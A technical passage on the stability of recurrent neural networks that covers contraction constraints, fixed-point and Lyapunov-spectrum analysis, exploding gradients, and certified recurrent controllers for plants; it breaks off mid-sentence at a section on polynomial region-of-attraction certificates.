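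A stable A does not make the whole loop contract either. The one-dimensional loop h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) + tanh(2h(k)) has A = 0.5 but settles at about 2 or -2, depending on its start. Replacing tanh(2h(k)) with h(k) makes the state grow without limit. *Looped World Models* (2026) claims that keeping the spectral norm of A below 1 guarantees that the state does not explode. That is true only if the nonlinear part is also suitably limited, for example by normalising its output.

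Measurements show the same gap. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports spectral radii of A between 0.45 and 0.52 for three models trained without this constraint. It cautions that training does not guarantee such values and that the linear analysis does not hold for models that normalise the state between passes. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that the whole block does not contract in the ordinary norm at any setting tested, so Miller and Hardt's theorem does not apply to it directly. The block might still contract under some other distance.

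### Checking the network that will actually run

Rounding can undo a constraint that held during training. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in deep learning, has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so it stores an entry of 0.999 as exactly 1. A component whose memory of past inputs should fade then sums them forever. Rounding a full 100 × 100 weight matrix to multiples of 1/128 typically changes its spectral norm by no more than about 0.045, and the change cannot exceed 0.39. A network trained to a norm of 0.99 may therefore fail the test after rounding, while one trained to 0.9 will probably pass. Repeating the test on the stored weights is safest. For a REN, this means inserting the rounded A, B, C and D into the contraction condition, with P and Q from training.

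Rounding the state is less dangerous because it acts like a small change of input. With a contraction factor of 0.9 per step, rounding errors of at most δ per step add up to less than 10δ, measured in the metric in which the network contracts.

A constraint may also cover only one layer. If contracting layers form a chain in which each feeds only the next, the effect of the whole chain's starting state fades, because the input to each layer converges once the layers before it have converged. This argument fails if a later layer connects back to an earlier one, or if the model's predictions are fed back as its next inputs, as they are when language models generate text or simulators run past the end of their data.

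If a stable model fits poorly, the constraint may be stricter than stability requires. On the F-16 data, an earlier contracting network had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the contracting REN, so the extra error came from the parameterisation. One can also train the same architecture with contraction factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. If the error on held-out data keeps falling as the factor approaches 1, the task probably needs longer memory. If the error barely changes, the poor fit is more likely to come from the number of neurons, the training settings or the data.

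## Measuring the dynamics of a trained network

When no test on the weights succeeds, we can still learn a lot about a network by running it and examining its Jacobians. The results hold for the states and inputs we tried, and generalising them to others takes care.

### Searching for fixed points

If we run a network until it settles, we find only stable fixed points. Saddles matter as well, because they usually lie on the boundary between two basins of attraction. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find both kinds by minimising

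q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

where F(x) is the velocity of the state, for example -x + W f(x) + b in Hopfield form. In discrete time, the change of state over one step takes its place. The search runs as follows:

1. Run the network on its task and pick several hundred of the states it visits.
2. Fix the input at one value and minimise q from each of these states.
3. If q falls to the optimiser's numerical tolerance, record a fixed point. If it stops at a clearly higher value, record a slow point.
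4. Remove duplicates, compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and read stability from its eigenvalues.

Slow points exist because q can have a minimum where the velocity is not zero. The gradient of q is JᵀF, where J is the Jacobian, so this can happen only where J has a zero eigenvalue. For example, as v decreases, the two upper fixed points of the neuron dx/dt = -x + tanh(2x + v) merge and vanish at v ≈ -0.533. At v = -0.54, q still has a minimum near x = 0.71, where the speed is 0.0036. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a "ghost". A state that starts at x = 1 takes about 40 relaxation times to pass it, then settles near x = -0.99.

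Sussillo and Barak's largest network had 1,000 neurons and three inputs that delivered occasional pulses of 1 or -1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on the matching input. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three signs. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To see what the saddles did, Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was strong enough to carry it past the saddle to the next stable point.

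A second network, with 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to remember two numbers that could take any value. The search found only two true fixed points, which could not explain this memory. It also found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with q below 10⁻⁴, and the state's position on this sheet encoded the two numbers. The state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter during a trial of about 30 seconds. Whether a point counts as slow therefore depends on the length of the task. At q = 10⁻⁴ the speed is 0.014, and a state moving at that constant speed would travel about 0.4 in 30 time units and 14 in 1,000.

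The search doesn't find cycles or chaotic sets directly, though a fixed point can help explain a cycle. A third network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Each orbit surrounded a fixed point with two unstable directions, and the imaginary part of the fixed point's unstable eigenvalues closely matched the output frequency. They matched because the linear approximation around the fixed point remained fairly accurate as far out as the orbit, which is not true of every oscillating network.

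### Computing Lyapunov exponents

Away from fixed points, the Jacobian changes from step to step, so we have to follow small differences along a whole trajectory. For a single neuron, the Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the absolute slope of the map along the trajectory. The neuron x(k+1) = tanh(2x(k)) has slope 2(1 - 0.9575²) ≈ 0.166 at its fixed point 0.9575, so each step there shrinks a small difference to about a sixth of its size, and the exponent is ln 0.166 ≈ -1.79.

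The average must leave out the approach to the attractor. When the state starts at 0.1, the first three slopes are above 1, and the average over the first six steps is only -0.39.

For n neurons there are n exponents, which together form the Lyapunov spectrum. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, compute it with the standard method:

1. Run the network until it reaches its attractor, and discard this part.
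2. Take a matrix Q with n orthonormal columns. Each column represents a small displacement of the state.
3. At every step, multiply Q by the Jacobian at the current state and then advance the state. For a discrete-time firing-rate network, the Jacobian is DW.
4. Every few steps, factorise the result as QR, where the new Q has orthonormal columns and R is upper triangular with a positive diagonal. Continue with the new Q, and add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total for its column.
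5. Divide the n totals by the elapsed time.

Without step 4, all the columns would turn towards the direction of fastest growth until they were numerically indistinguishable. We should also discard the earliest contributions to the totals, because Q is still turning into position when they are added. Ten columns are enough to find the ten largest exponents.

For a bounded trajectory under constant input, the largest exponents usually have the following meaning:

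| Largest exponents | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| all negative | fixed point or cycle | fixed point |
| one zero, the rest negative | motion that never quite repeats, without chaos | limit cycle |
| at least one positive | chaos | chaos |

A limit cycle in continuous time has a zero exponent because a displacement along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks on average. In the last row, a positive exponent indicates chaos only if the trajectory doesn't settle at a fixed point or cycle. For example, if the neuron with w = 2 starts at exactly 0, its exponent is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but it stays at 0, which is an unstable fixed point. The table also leaves out borderline cases such as the neuron with w = 1, which converges to 0 although its exponent is zero. Computed exponents are never exactly zero, so it helps to repeat the calculation with longer runs and different starting points.

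In continuous time, the sum of all the Lyapunov exponents equals the time-averaged trace of the Jacobian WD - I, which gives a simple check on the program that computes them. If no neuron connects to itself, the trace is always -n for a network of n neurons, so the exponents must average -1 per relaxation time, whether or not the network is chaotic.

### What the spectra show

The spectrum also gives an estimate of the attractor's dimension. The sum of the k largest exponents is the growth rate of a small k-dimensional volume. With exponents of 0.5, 0 and -1.5, areas grow at the rate 0.5 while volumes shrink at the rate 1, so the dimension lies between 2 and 3. The Kaplan–Yorke formula interpolates to give 2 + 0.5/1.5 ≈ 2.33. The sum of the positive exponents, 0.5 here, estimates the entropy rate, which measures how fast undetectable differences between starting states become detectable.

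Engelken and colleagues computed full spectra for the large random tanh networks described earlier. In large enough networks, the shape of the spectrum did not depend on the number of neurons, so the attractor's dimension and the entropy rate both grew in proportion to network size. The dimension stayed below 10% of the number of neurons, however strong the weights. Beyond a certain strength, stronger weights lowered the dimension slightly, because more neurons were saturated at any moment and fewer directions were unstable.

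*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) has since derived these spectra in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the initial derivation. The theory agrees closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons, but it assumes without proof that two limits can be taken in either order.

Principal component analysis, a common way to estimate the dimension of neural activity, counts the directions in which the activity varies most. Engelken and colleagues got clearly different answers when they applied it to the states x and to the outputs tanh(x). The Kaplan–Yorke dimension, by contrast, does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, but it does depend on the simulation's step size. At strong coupling, large steps greatly increased both this dimension and the entropy rate, so a coarse simulation can make a continuous-time network look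 more chaotic than it is.

Training can change the spectrum. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network of 200 neurons to produce a sine wave. Afterwards its largest exponent was zero and the others were negative, which is the pattern the table gives for a limit cycle. They also trained networks of 500 neurons on the same task with three algorithms, and full-FORCE gave a more negative largest exponent than the other two. The exponents can thus reveal a difference in stability between networks that perform the same task.

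### Chaos and exploding gradients

Training a recurrent network usually involves computing how each weight affects the loss at later times. This calculation contains the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one, which is the product of the Jacobians in between. The Lyapunov exponents describe how this product grows or shrinks. If the largest exponent is 0.1 per step, the derivative grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 steps. For the neuron with w = 2 at its stable fixed point, the derivative falls to about 10⁻⁸ in ten steps.

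Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove this observation for standard recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks. If the network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the gradient of the loss stays bounded. If it converges to a chaotic attractor, the gradient diverges for almost every starting state. This is true even of LSTMs, which were designed to prevent such problems. The only certain way to avoid exploding gradients is to rule out positive Lyapunov exponents, but this also prevents the network from reproducing chaotic data.

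Their remedy changes the training procedure and leaves the network as it is. Every τ steps, they replace the network's state with one computed from the data, which stops errors from growing further and cuts the product of Jacobians. If τ is too short, the network never has to learn slow patterns, and if it is too long, the gradients explode. They suggest

τ = ln 2 / λ,

the time in which a small error doubles, where λ is the largest exponent of the data. We can estimate λ from the recorded series before training begins. For temperatures from a weather station in Jena, λ is about 0.017 per time step, which gives τ ≈ 41.

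On these data and on two standard chaotic systems, the best training intervals agreed well with the formula for all three network types tested. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, did much worse. Mikhaeil and colleagues also cut the data into pieces of the same length without resetting the state to the data, and this failed too.

Gradients can explode without chaos when training moves a network through a sudden change in its dynamics. A ReLU neuron with self-weight a < 1 and input 1 has its fixed point at 1/(1 - a), whose derivative with respect to a is 1/(1 - a)². At a = 0.99 the fixed point is 100 and the derivative is 10,000. Both go to infinity as a approaches 1. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradients explode in piecewise-linear networks of any size when a stable fixed point or cycle goes to infinity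 in this way. The paper also reports one such event in a network being trained on recordings from a rodent neuron. The network reproduced the neuron's spikes well just before the event, but then its state diverged towards minus infinity and the loss jumped.

### Exact answers for piecewise-linear networks

For tanh networks, a numerical search only approximates the fixed points. With ReLU we can calculate them exactly, because the network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Eisenmann and colleagues study

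x(k+1) = Ax(k) + W ReLU(x(k)) + h,

where A is diagonal and h is constant. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose state is positive and a 0 for the others. A fixed point with this on/off pattern must satisfy

x = (I - A - WD)⁻¹h,

provided that the inverse exists. We solve for x and check whether its signs match D. If they do, x is a fixed point, and the eigenvalues of A + WD determine its stability. If they don't, the solution is "virtual" and the network has no such fixed point.

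The two mutually inhibiting neurons with weights of -1.2 and inputs of 1, in discrete-time Hopfield form (A = 0), have four patterns to check:

| Neurons assumed to be on | Solution | Signs match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 1) | no | virtual |
| only the first | (1, -0.2) | yes | stable |
| only the second | (-0.2, 1) | yes | stable |
| both | (0.45, 0.45) | yes | unstable |

We can find cycles the same way. For a cycle of length two, we choose an on/off pattern for each step, combine the two linear maps and solve one linear system. If both neurons are off at one step and on at the next, the solution alternates between (-0.2, -0.2) and (1, 1). These signs match the chosen patterns, so the network does have this cycle. The cycle is stable because any small difference disappears while both neurons are off. This network has three attractors, and searching only for fixed points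 would miss the cycle.

With M neurons there are 2^M patterns, and about 2^(Mk) combinations for cycles of length k. For ten neurons and cycles of length five, that is about 10¹⁵. The algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, SCYFI, avoids trying them all:

1. Choose k patterns at random and solve for the candidate cycle.
2. If all the signs match and the cycle is new, record it.
3. Otherwise, read the k patterns off the signs of the candidate and solve again.
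4. After a set number of failures, restart from new random patterns.

In the example, starting with both neurons off gives (1, 1). Both values are positive, so the next attempt assumes both neurons are on, which gives the unstable fixed point. Finding the two stable ones requires other starting patterns.

In tests with two-neuron networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried grew only linearly with the length of the cycle. In larger networks built to contain one known fixed point, the search effort depended on the eigenvalues but grew polynomially or more slowly in the cases Eisenmann and colleagues considered realistic. They prove fast convergence only under extra assumptions on the weights. Every fixed point or cycle that SCYFI reports is real, up to rounding, but a finite search can miss some. The search also stops at a maximum cycle length and doesn't cover chaotic attractors, so finding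 nothing more does not rule out other attractors.

### Finding the boundaries between basins

How large a disturbance a network can take before it moves to another attractor depends on the boundaries between the basins of attraction. Such a boundary typically consists of the states that converge to a saddle. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) traces this boundary in piecewise-linear networks. Near the saddle, the boundary is a flat piece spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. The algorithm picks random points on this piece, runs the network backwards from them until they enter neighbouring linear regions, fits a new piece there and repeats.

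Running the network backwards requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. The pair in the table violates this because every state with both neurons off leads to (1, 1). The assumption is more reasonable for networks that model a physical process in continuous time, where trajectories cannot merge.

The same algorithm can trace the set of states that move away from the saddle. If this set crosses the set of states that converge to the saddle, there is a chaotic set nearby. Such a crossing is firmer evidence of chaos than irregular-looking output, but typical trajectories may still end up outside the chaotic set.

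For networks with other activations, *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar, 2025) trains a second neural network to represent a function ψ that grows exponentially along every trajectory, ψ(x(t)) = e^(λt) ψ(x(0)) with λ > 0. If ψ starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the states where ψ = 0 form the boundary. Dabholkar applied the method to recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks and used ψ to design efficient disturbances that push the state across the boundary. Since ψ is a trained approximation, one should check the boundary by simulating from both sides of it.

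### What a sample of runs can establish

The most common stability check is to start the network from many random states and see whether it always settles. Suppose 3,000 independent starts all converge. If a fraction p of starts failed to converge, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 - p)^3000. This drops below 5% when p is above about 0.1%, so with 95% confidence at most about one start in 1,000 fails. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

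The bound applies only to initial states drawn from the same distribution and to the input used in the test. It also does not show that the network has a single attractor, unless we check where each run ended. One confirmed failure to converge disproves global convergence.

Small basins are easy to miss in high dimensions. For example, a 100-neuron network whose states lie between -1 and 1 might have an unwanted attractor whose basin contains exactly the states with all components between -0.9 and 0.9. This basin covers 90% of each component's range but only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003% of the volume, so 3,000 uniformly random starts have about an 8% chance of hitting it at least once. Yet if the network starts from zero, as many do, it will end up on the unwanted attractor every time. It is therefore better to sample starts from the states that occur in use and add some deliberately unusual ones.

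A long transient can be mistaken for a fixed point or for chaos. A run that stops after 20 relaxation times could record the neuron with v = -0.54 as settled near 0.71, although it has no fixed point there. The random networks with strong self-excitation described earlier eventually settle, but their Lyapunov exponent is positive over any practical measurement time.

Running the fixed-point search from the last state of each run catches many false reports of convergence. For a ReLU network, we can also prove that a particular run converges. If the linear map around a stable fixed point shrinks distances in some norm, we draw a ball in that norm around the point, small enough that no neuron switches on or off inside it. Every run that enters this ball converges to the fixed point.

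A negative Lyapunov exponent shows only that very small disturbances die out, so a large one can still have a lasting effect. The neuron with w = 2 has an exponent of -1.79 at both of its memories, but a push of more than 0.9575 towards zero moves it from one to the other. Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several attractors. Clark mentions a more extreme case called "stable chaos", in which infinitesimal disturbances to a network of spiking neurons die out, but removing a single spike can change all later activity.

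All of these measurements can change when the input does. Engelken and colleagues gave each neuron in a chaotic random network its own randomly fluctuating input, then repeated the same input from different starting states. Stronger input lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent, and strong enough input made it negative, so runs from different starting states converged. Strong input saturates more neurons and makes the Jacobian change faster, so that growth in one direction does not last. A network that is chaotic without input may therefore respond quite reliably in use.

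An input can also restore chaos. Suppose we add a bias of 100 to every neuron of a chaotic tanh network with 100 neurons and moderate weights. Without input, all neurons saturate, and we find a single, extremely stable state in every test. A constant input of -100 cancels the bias, and the chaos returns. Trained biases are rarely this large, but they can hide instability in the same way.

To test whether a network forgets its starting state under realistic conditions, we can record the inputs it receives in use, feed the recording to two copies with different starting states, and measure the distance between their states. A controller's inputs depend on its earlier outputs, so a recording made from one starting state would not match the inputs it would receive from another. Each test run of a controller therefore has to include the plant, the system it controls.

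## Certifying a recurrent controller together with its plant

A controller reads measurements from its plant and sends back control signals, so each system's output is the other's input. The single neuron with w = 0.5 showed that feedback can destroy stability, and this can happen even when the plant and the controller are both stable. Take a plant with state x and a controller with state z:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + z(k)
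z(k+1) = tanh(0.5z(k) + x(k))

The plant and the controller each contract by a factor of 0.5 per step if we treat the other's signal as an outside input. But when they are connected, the closed loop behaves near zero like a linear system with the matrix [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]], whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and -0.5. If the plant state x and the controller state z start small and equal, both grow by about 50% per step at first, and the plant settles at about 1.97 or -1.97 instead of 0.

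The loop is unstable because signals grow as they travel around it. A lasting input of size 1 can push the plant's state to 1/(1 - 0.5) = 2. The same limit applies to the controller, so a signal can come back up to four times as large. If we replace z(k) in the plant equation with gz(k), this factor becomes 4|g|, and the loop is stable if 4|g| is below 1. This condition is called the small-gain test. For positive g the test is exact, because the larger eigenvalue reaches 1 at g = 0.25. For negative g the controller's feedback opposes the plant's state, and the eigenvalues reach absolute value 1 only at g = -0.75. The test misses most of these stable loops because it ignores the sign of g.

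A certificate for both states together can take the signs into account. Let g = -0.5, and suppose two trajectories differ by a in x and by b in z. After one step they differ by 0.5a - 0.5b in x and by at most |a + 0.5b| in z. If we measure the squared distance as 2a² + b², its new value is at most

2(0.5a - 0.5b)² + (a + 0.5b)² = 0.75(2a² + b²),

so the closed loop contracts. The squared distance a²/|g| + b² works in the same way for every g between -0.75 and 0.

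### Why some certificates can only be regional

Many plants are unstable without control, and real motors and valves have limits. Take

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with u between -1 and 1.

At x = 5, the strongest correction gives 6 - 1 = 5, so the state can at best stay where it is. From 5.1 it moves to at least 5.12 and then 5.144, and no controller can bring it back. From 4.9 a controller can bring the state to zero in 22 steps, but only by applying the strongest correction for the first 21. A valid certificate therefore cannot cover all starting states. It can cover at most the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the desired equilibrium, and here that region must lie between -5 and 5.

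As an example of a regional certificate, let u = -sat(1.2x), where sat cuts its argument off at -1 and 1. We can write sat(v) as s·v, where s lies between 0 and 1 and decreases as |v| grows beyond 1. If we know only that s lies in this range, we have to allow for s = 0, which means no control, and the plant is then unstable. But if |x| is at most 4.5, then |v| is at most 5.4 and s is at least 1/5.4. The next state is 1.2(1 - s)x, which is at most 0.978 times as large as x. The state therefore shrinks and stays in the range where the bound on s holds. The same argument works for any bound on |x| below 5, so the regional certificate is not conservative in this example.

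### Training with a certificate for the whole loop

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, train a recurrent controller and keep a certificate for the closed loop at every stage of training. In the basic version the plant is linear:

x(k+1) = A_G x(k) + B_G u(k), y(k) = C_G x(k).

The controller receives only the measurements y. It needs memory if these leave something out, for example to work out a speed from successive positions. Its own state ξ starts at zero, and it computes

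w(k) = f(C₂ξ(k) + D₃y(k))
u(k) = C₁ξ(k) + D₁w(k) + D₂y(k)
ξ(k+1) = A_K ξ(k) + B₁w(k) + B₂y(k).

There are no biases and f(0) = 0, so zero is a fixed point of the loop. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. Bound the activation. For tanh and ReLU, f(v) always lies between 0 and v. This is called a sector bound. It compares each input with zero, whereas a slope bound compares any two inputs. It is enough here because the aim is convergence to zero and not contraction. Writing f(v) = (v + z)/2 turns the bound into |z| ≤ |v| for each neuron.
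2. Join the two systems. Let ζ contain the plant's state x and the controller's state ξ. The loop becomes ζ(k+1) = 𝒜ζ(k) + ℬz(k), and the inputs to the neurons are v(k) = 𝒞ζ(k).
3. Look for a positive definite matrix P and positive multipliers λ_i such that V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ satisfies

V(ζ(k+1)) - ρ²V(ζ(k)) + Σ_i λ_i(v_i² - z_i²) ≤ 0

for every ζ and z.

The sum is never negative for the real neurons, so at each step V shrinks to at most ρ² times its previous value. Therefore |x(k)| ≤ √κ ρᵏ |x(0)|, where κ is the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. As with the isolated networks earlier, the state can grow substantially before it decays if κ is large.

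For a controller that has already been trained, the condition in step 3 is an LMI in P and the multipliers. During training the weights are unknown too, and the condition multiplies them by P. Gu and colleagues first rewrite it in an equivalent form:

[[ρ²P, 0, 𝒜ᵀ, 𝒞ᵀ], [0, Λ, ℬᵀ, 0], [𝒜, ℬ, P⁻¹, 0], [𝒞, 0, 0, Λ⁻¹]] ⪰ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and "⪰ 0" means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The weights now stand alone, after a change of variables that we can undo at the end. But P appears together with its inverse, so the condition is still not convex.

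The remedy is to treat the inverse as the unknown and replace P by a tangent. For a single number q = 1/p, the curve 1/q lies above its tangent at the previous solution p̄, which gives

1/q ≥ 2p̄ - p̄²q.

The same inequality holds for matrices. Substituting the right-hand side for P, and the corresponding expression for Λ, makes the condition linear in all the unknowns. The new condition is stricter, so every controller that passes it also satisfies the original. The approximation is good near the last solution but poor far from it. With p̄ = 1, the tangent gives 0.9 at q = 1.1, where the true value is 0.909, but 0 at q = 2, where the true value is 0.5.

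Training alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient step, a form of reinforcement learning that tries randomly varied actions and changes the weights to favour those that earned more reward. The second projects the weights onto the set that satisfies the convex condition, while keeping the certificate close to the previous one. The new P and Λ become the tangent point for the next round. Because the tangent touches the curve at the previous solution, the previous controller always satisfies the new condition, so the projection always has a solution. Gu and colleagues take the initial P from a classical LMI method for designing linear controllers.

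Earlier work on stable recurrent controllers (Anderson and others, 2007; Knight and Anderson, 2011) used non-convex conditions and restricted each update to a small box around the previous weights. The tangent allows much larger updates.

Neurons that always output zero satisfy the sector bound, so for ρ below 1 the condition can hold only if the linear part of the controller stabilises the plant on its own. The neurons can still improve the reward. The guarantee can cover all starting states, even for an unstable plant, because the linear part has no limit on its output. If the motor saturates, the guarantee no longer covers all starting states.

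### What Gu and colleagues assume about the plant

In the basic version, the designer must know A_G, B_G and C_G exactly. The plant must also be stabilisable and detectable, meaning the control signal can influence every unstable part of it and the measurements reveal every unstable part. The reward can be unknown, since the method uses only its observed value.

A second version allows the plant to be nonlinear or partly unknown. The designer supplies a linear model and collects everything else in a block Δ. All that is known about Δ is an inequality relating its input and output. The inequality can apply at each moment or to sums over time, so Δ can represent a friction curve or dynamics the model leaves out. Δ enters the LMI the same way as the activation function, with its own multiplier.

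In an inverted pendulum, for example, gravity acts through the sine of the angle θ. The linear model replaces sin θ with θ, and the error θ - sin θ goes into Δ. Gu and colleagues bound this error by 0.41θ for positive angles up to 1.4 radians (80 degrees), and symmetrically for negative ones. The bound is valid but somewhat loose, since the ratio of the error to θ never exceeds 0.30 in this range. The theorem assumes that the bound holds at all times, so the result for the pendulum is regional and requires the angle to stay within the range. The estimate above shows that it does for all initial states with |x(0)| below 1.4/√κ.

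### Results on six simulated tasks

Gu and colleagues compared their method with the same policy-gradient algorithm without the projection. They trained each version with three different random seeds. The controllers had 16 state components and 16 tanh neurons, or 20 of each for the power grid.

| Task | Plant states | Measured | ρ | Policy gradient without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, linear | 2 | 1 | 1 | diverged from some starts |
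| Inverted pendulum, nonlinear | 2 | 1 | 1 | diverged from some starts |
| Pole on a cart, linearised | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | diverged from some starts |
| Two-link arm with one motor, linearised | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | diverged from some starts |
| Steering a car along a lane | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | converged |
| Power grid with ten generators | 20 | 10 | 0.98 | diverged from some starts |

With the projection, all trajectories shown converged on every task. The baseline diverged on every task except steering, and Gu and colleagues point out that the car is stable without control.

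With ρ = 0.98, the bound on the state halves about every 34 steps. For the two pendulums, ρ = 1, so the bound does not shrink and the certificate guarantees only that a small disturbance stays small. The pendulums did return to the upright position in simulation, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

The comparison shows that a policy can earn a good reward in training and still diverge from some starting states. It provides less evidence about the value of a recurrent network. Five of the six plants were linear, and the rewards were quadratic in the state and control signal, except that a run ended when a measurement left its permitted range. Control theory has long offered linear controllers for linear plants with quadratic rewards, but Gu and colleagues did not include one as a baseline. On three tasks their method reached its final performance after a single step, which suggests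 that most of the gain came from the projection onto stabilising controllers rather than from subsequent learning.

Each projection is a semidefinite program whose number of unknowns grows with the square of the controller's size. As with the LMIs for isolated networks, doubling the size could make the computation about 64 times slower. At the sizes tested, training took tens of minutes on a machine with 36 processor cores. When Gu and colleagues compared the two methods by computing time on the linear pendulum, the projection method still performed better. The projections add computation only during training, and the finished controller runs like any other network.

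### Doing without the tangent, or without the projection

The tangent is unnecessary for linear plants. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, divide P and its inverse into blocks for the plant and the controller, and multiply the matrix condition from both sides by a matrix built from these blocks. The products of unknowns then combine into new unknowns that appear linearly, and the weights can be recovered from them. This convex condition is equivalent to the original one, so it excludes no controller that the original would certify. Their controllers are the recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) described earlier. The method still needs a projection after each gradient step, and for nonlinear plants the convex condition is again only an approximation.

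Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, remove the projection as well. They use an idea from the 1970s called the Youla parameterisation. The controller runs a model of the plant, compares the predicted measurement with the actual one, and sends only the difference to the network:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L[y(k) - Cx̂(k)]
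u(k) = -Kx̂(k) + 𝒬(y - Cx̂)(k)

The matrices K and L come from standard linear design, and 𝒬 is any contracting network with bounded sensitivity to its input. This is safe because the network cannot affect its own input, so there is no loop around it that could amplify a signal. Subtracting the first equation from the plant's equation cancels the control signal u and leaves the prediction error x - x̂ following a stable linear system driven only by disturbances.

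To apply this to the unstable pair at the start of the section, we have the controller keep a prediction x̂(k+1) = 0.5x̂(k) + z(k) and feed it x - x̂ instead of x. The prediction error then halves at every step, regardless of z. The controller's input therefore decays to zero, followed by its state z and then the plant's state. The closed loop is now stable, although the plant and the network are unchanged.

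Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every controller for which the closed loop contracts and has bounded sensitivity can be written in this form. They use a REN for 𝒬. Because a REN contracts for all values of its parameters, training needs no constraint. They also show that a large enough REN can approximate any suitable 𝒬 as closely as desired. Their guarantee is stronger than that of Gu and colleagues because it covers disturbances and sensor noise.

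The tests used a linearised pole on a cart, with ten random seeds and two cost functions, one of which heavily penalised control signals above a limit. The Youla controller with a REN reached the lowest final cost in the fewest training epochs. An LSTM in the place of the REN achieved a similar cost but trained more slowly and came without a guarantee. The projected controller of Gu and colleagues seemed to get stuck in local minima after its first projection. The time per epoch also differed:

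| Neurons | 20 | 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection method, seconds | 0.64 | 2.98 | 8.43 | 18.77 | 36.76 |
| Youla with REN, seconds | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Some of this gap may come from the software, since the projection ran in Python and everything else in Julia. But software less easily explains why going from 20 to 140 neurons made the projection method 57 times slower and the Youla method only six times slower.

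Because every setting of the parameters gives a stable loop, Wang and colleagues could also train by random search, which tries many slightly altered controllers and compares how well they perform. None of these controllers can destabilise the plant if the model is right. Wang and colleagues' method requires a linear plant with known matrices, while Junnarkar and colleagues allow some nonlinearity and do not need K and L.

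### Designing the controller and the observer separately

For linear plants, engineers often design two parts independently. One is a feedback rule that would stabilise the plant if it knew the full state, and the other is an observer that estimates this state. The separation principle guarantees that the combination is stable. It fails for nonlinear systems in general, but Gokhale and colleagues prove a version based on contraction. For a plant dx/dt = F(x, u) it requires that

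- the plant contracts at some rate c_K when the feedback rule K receives the true state,
- the observer contracts at some rate c_O for all control signals and measurements,
- an estimate that is exactly right stays right, and
- the feedback rule and the plant respond to changes in their inputs by at most a fixed factor.

The plant's true state and the estimate are then both trajectories of the observer under the same inputs, so they approach each other at the rate c_O. The estimation error acts on the plant as a decaying disturbance, and its effect on a contracting plant also decays. Every trajectory of the closed loop therefore converges exponentially to the same equilibrium.

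Take the neuron dx/dt = -x + tanh(2x + u) as the plant. Without control it has two stable states, one on each side of zero. The feedback u = -1.5x̂ would reduce its self-weight from 2 to 0.5 if the estimate x̂ were exact. The observer

dx̂/dt = -x̂ + tanh(2x̂ + u + 1.5(x - x̂))

also has an effective self-weight of 0.5. Both contract at the rate 0.5, so the plant goes to zero from every start and with every initial estimate. The theorem also limits the damage a poor estimate can do. If the plant is at zero and the estimate is wrong by 0.1, the plant moves by at most about 0.11 before it returns.

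The observer in this example is a recurrent neuron. In general, when the plant is a firing-rate network with weights W, input matrix B and output matrix C, the first two requirements concern networks with weights W + BK and W - LC. Finding K and finding L are separate LMI problems. The observer and the feedback rule together form a recurrent controller.

Gokhale and colleagues show that the contraction LMI often cannot certify a plant and controller treated as one large network. If the controller reacts to the plant only through its own state, and the plant has no direct connection from its output back to its input, the joint LMI can hold only if the plant satisfies the LMI by itself. The neuron with self-weight 2 does not, so the joint LMI cannot certify it with any controller of this kind. The separation principle avoids the problem because it does not require the closed loop as a whole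 to contract.

### Certifying a region of attraction with polynomials

The LMIs above know the activation function only through an inequality, so they also have to allow for functions that the network does not use. For ReLU an exact description is available. The output y = ReLU(s) is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y - s ≥ 0 and y(y - s) = 0,

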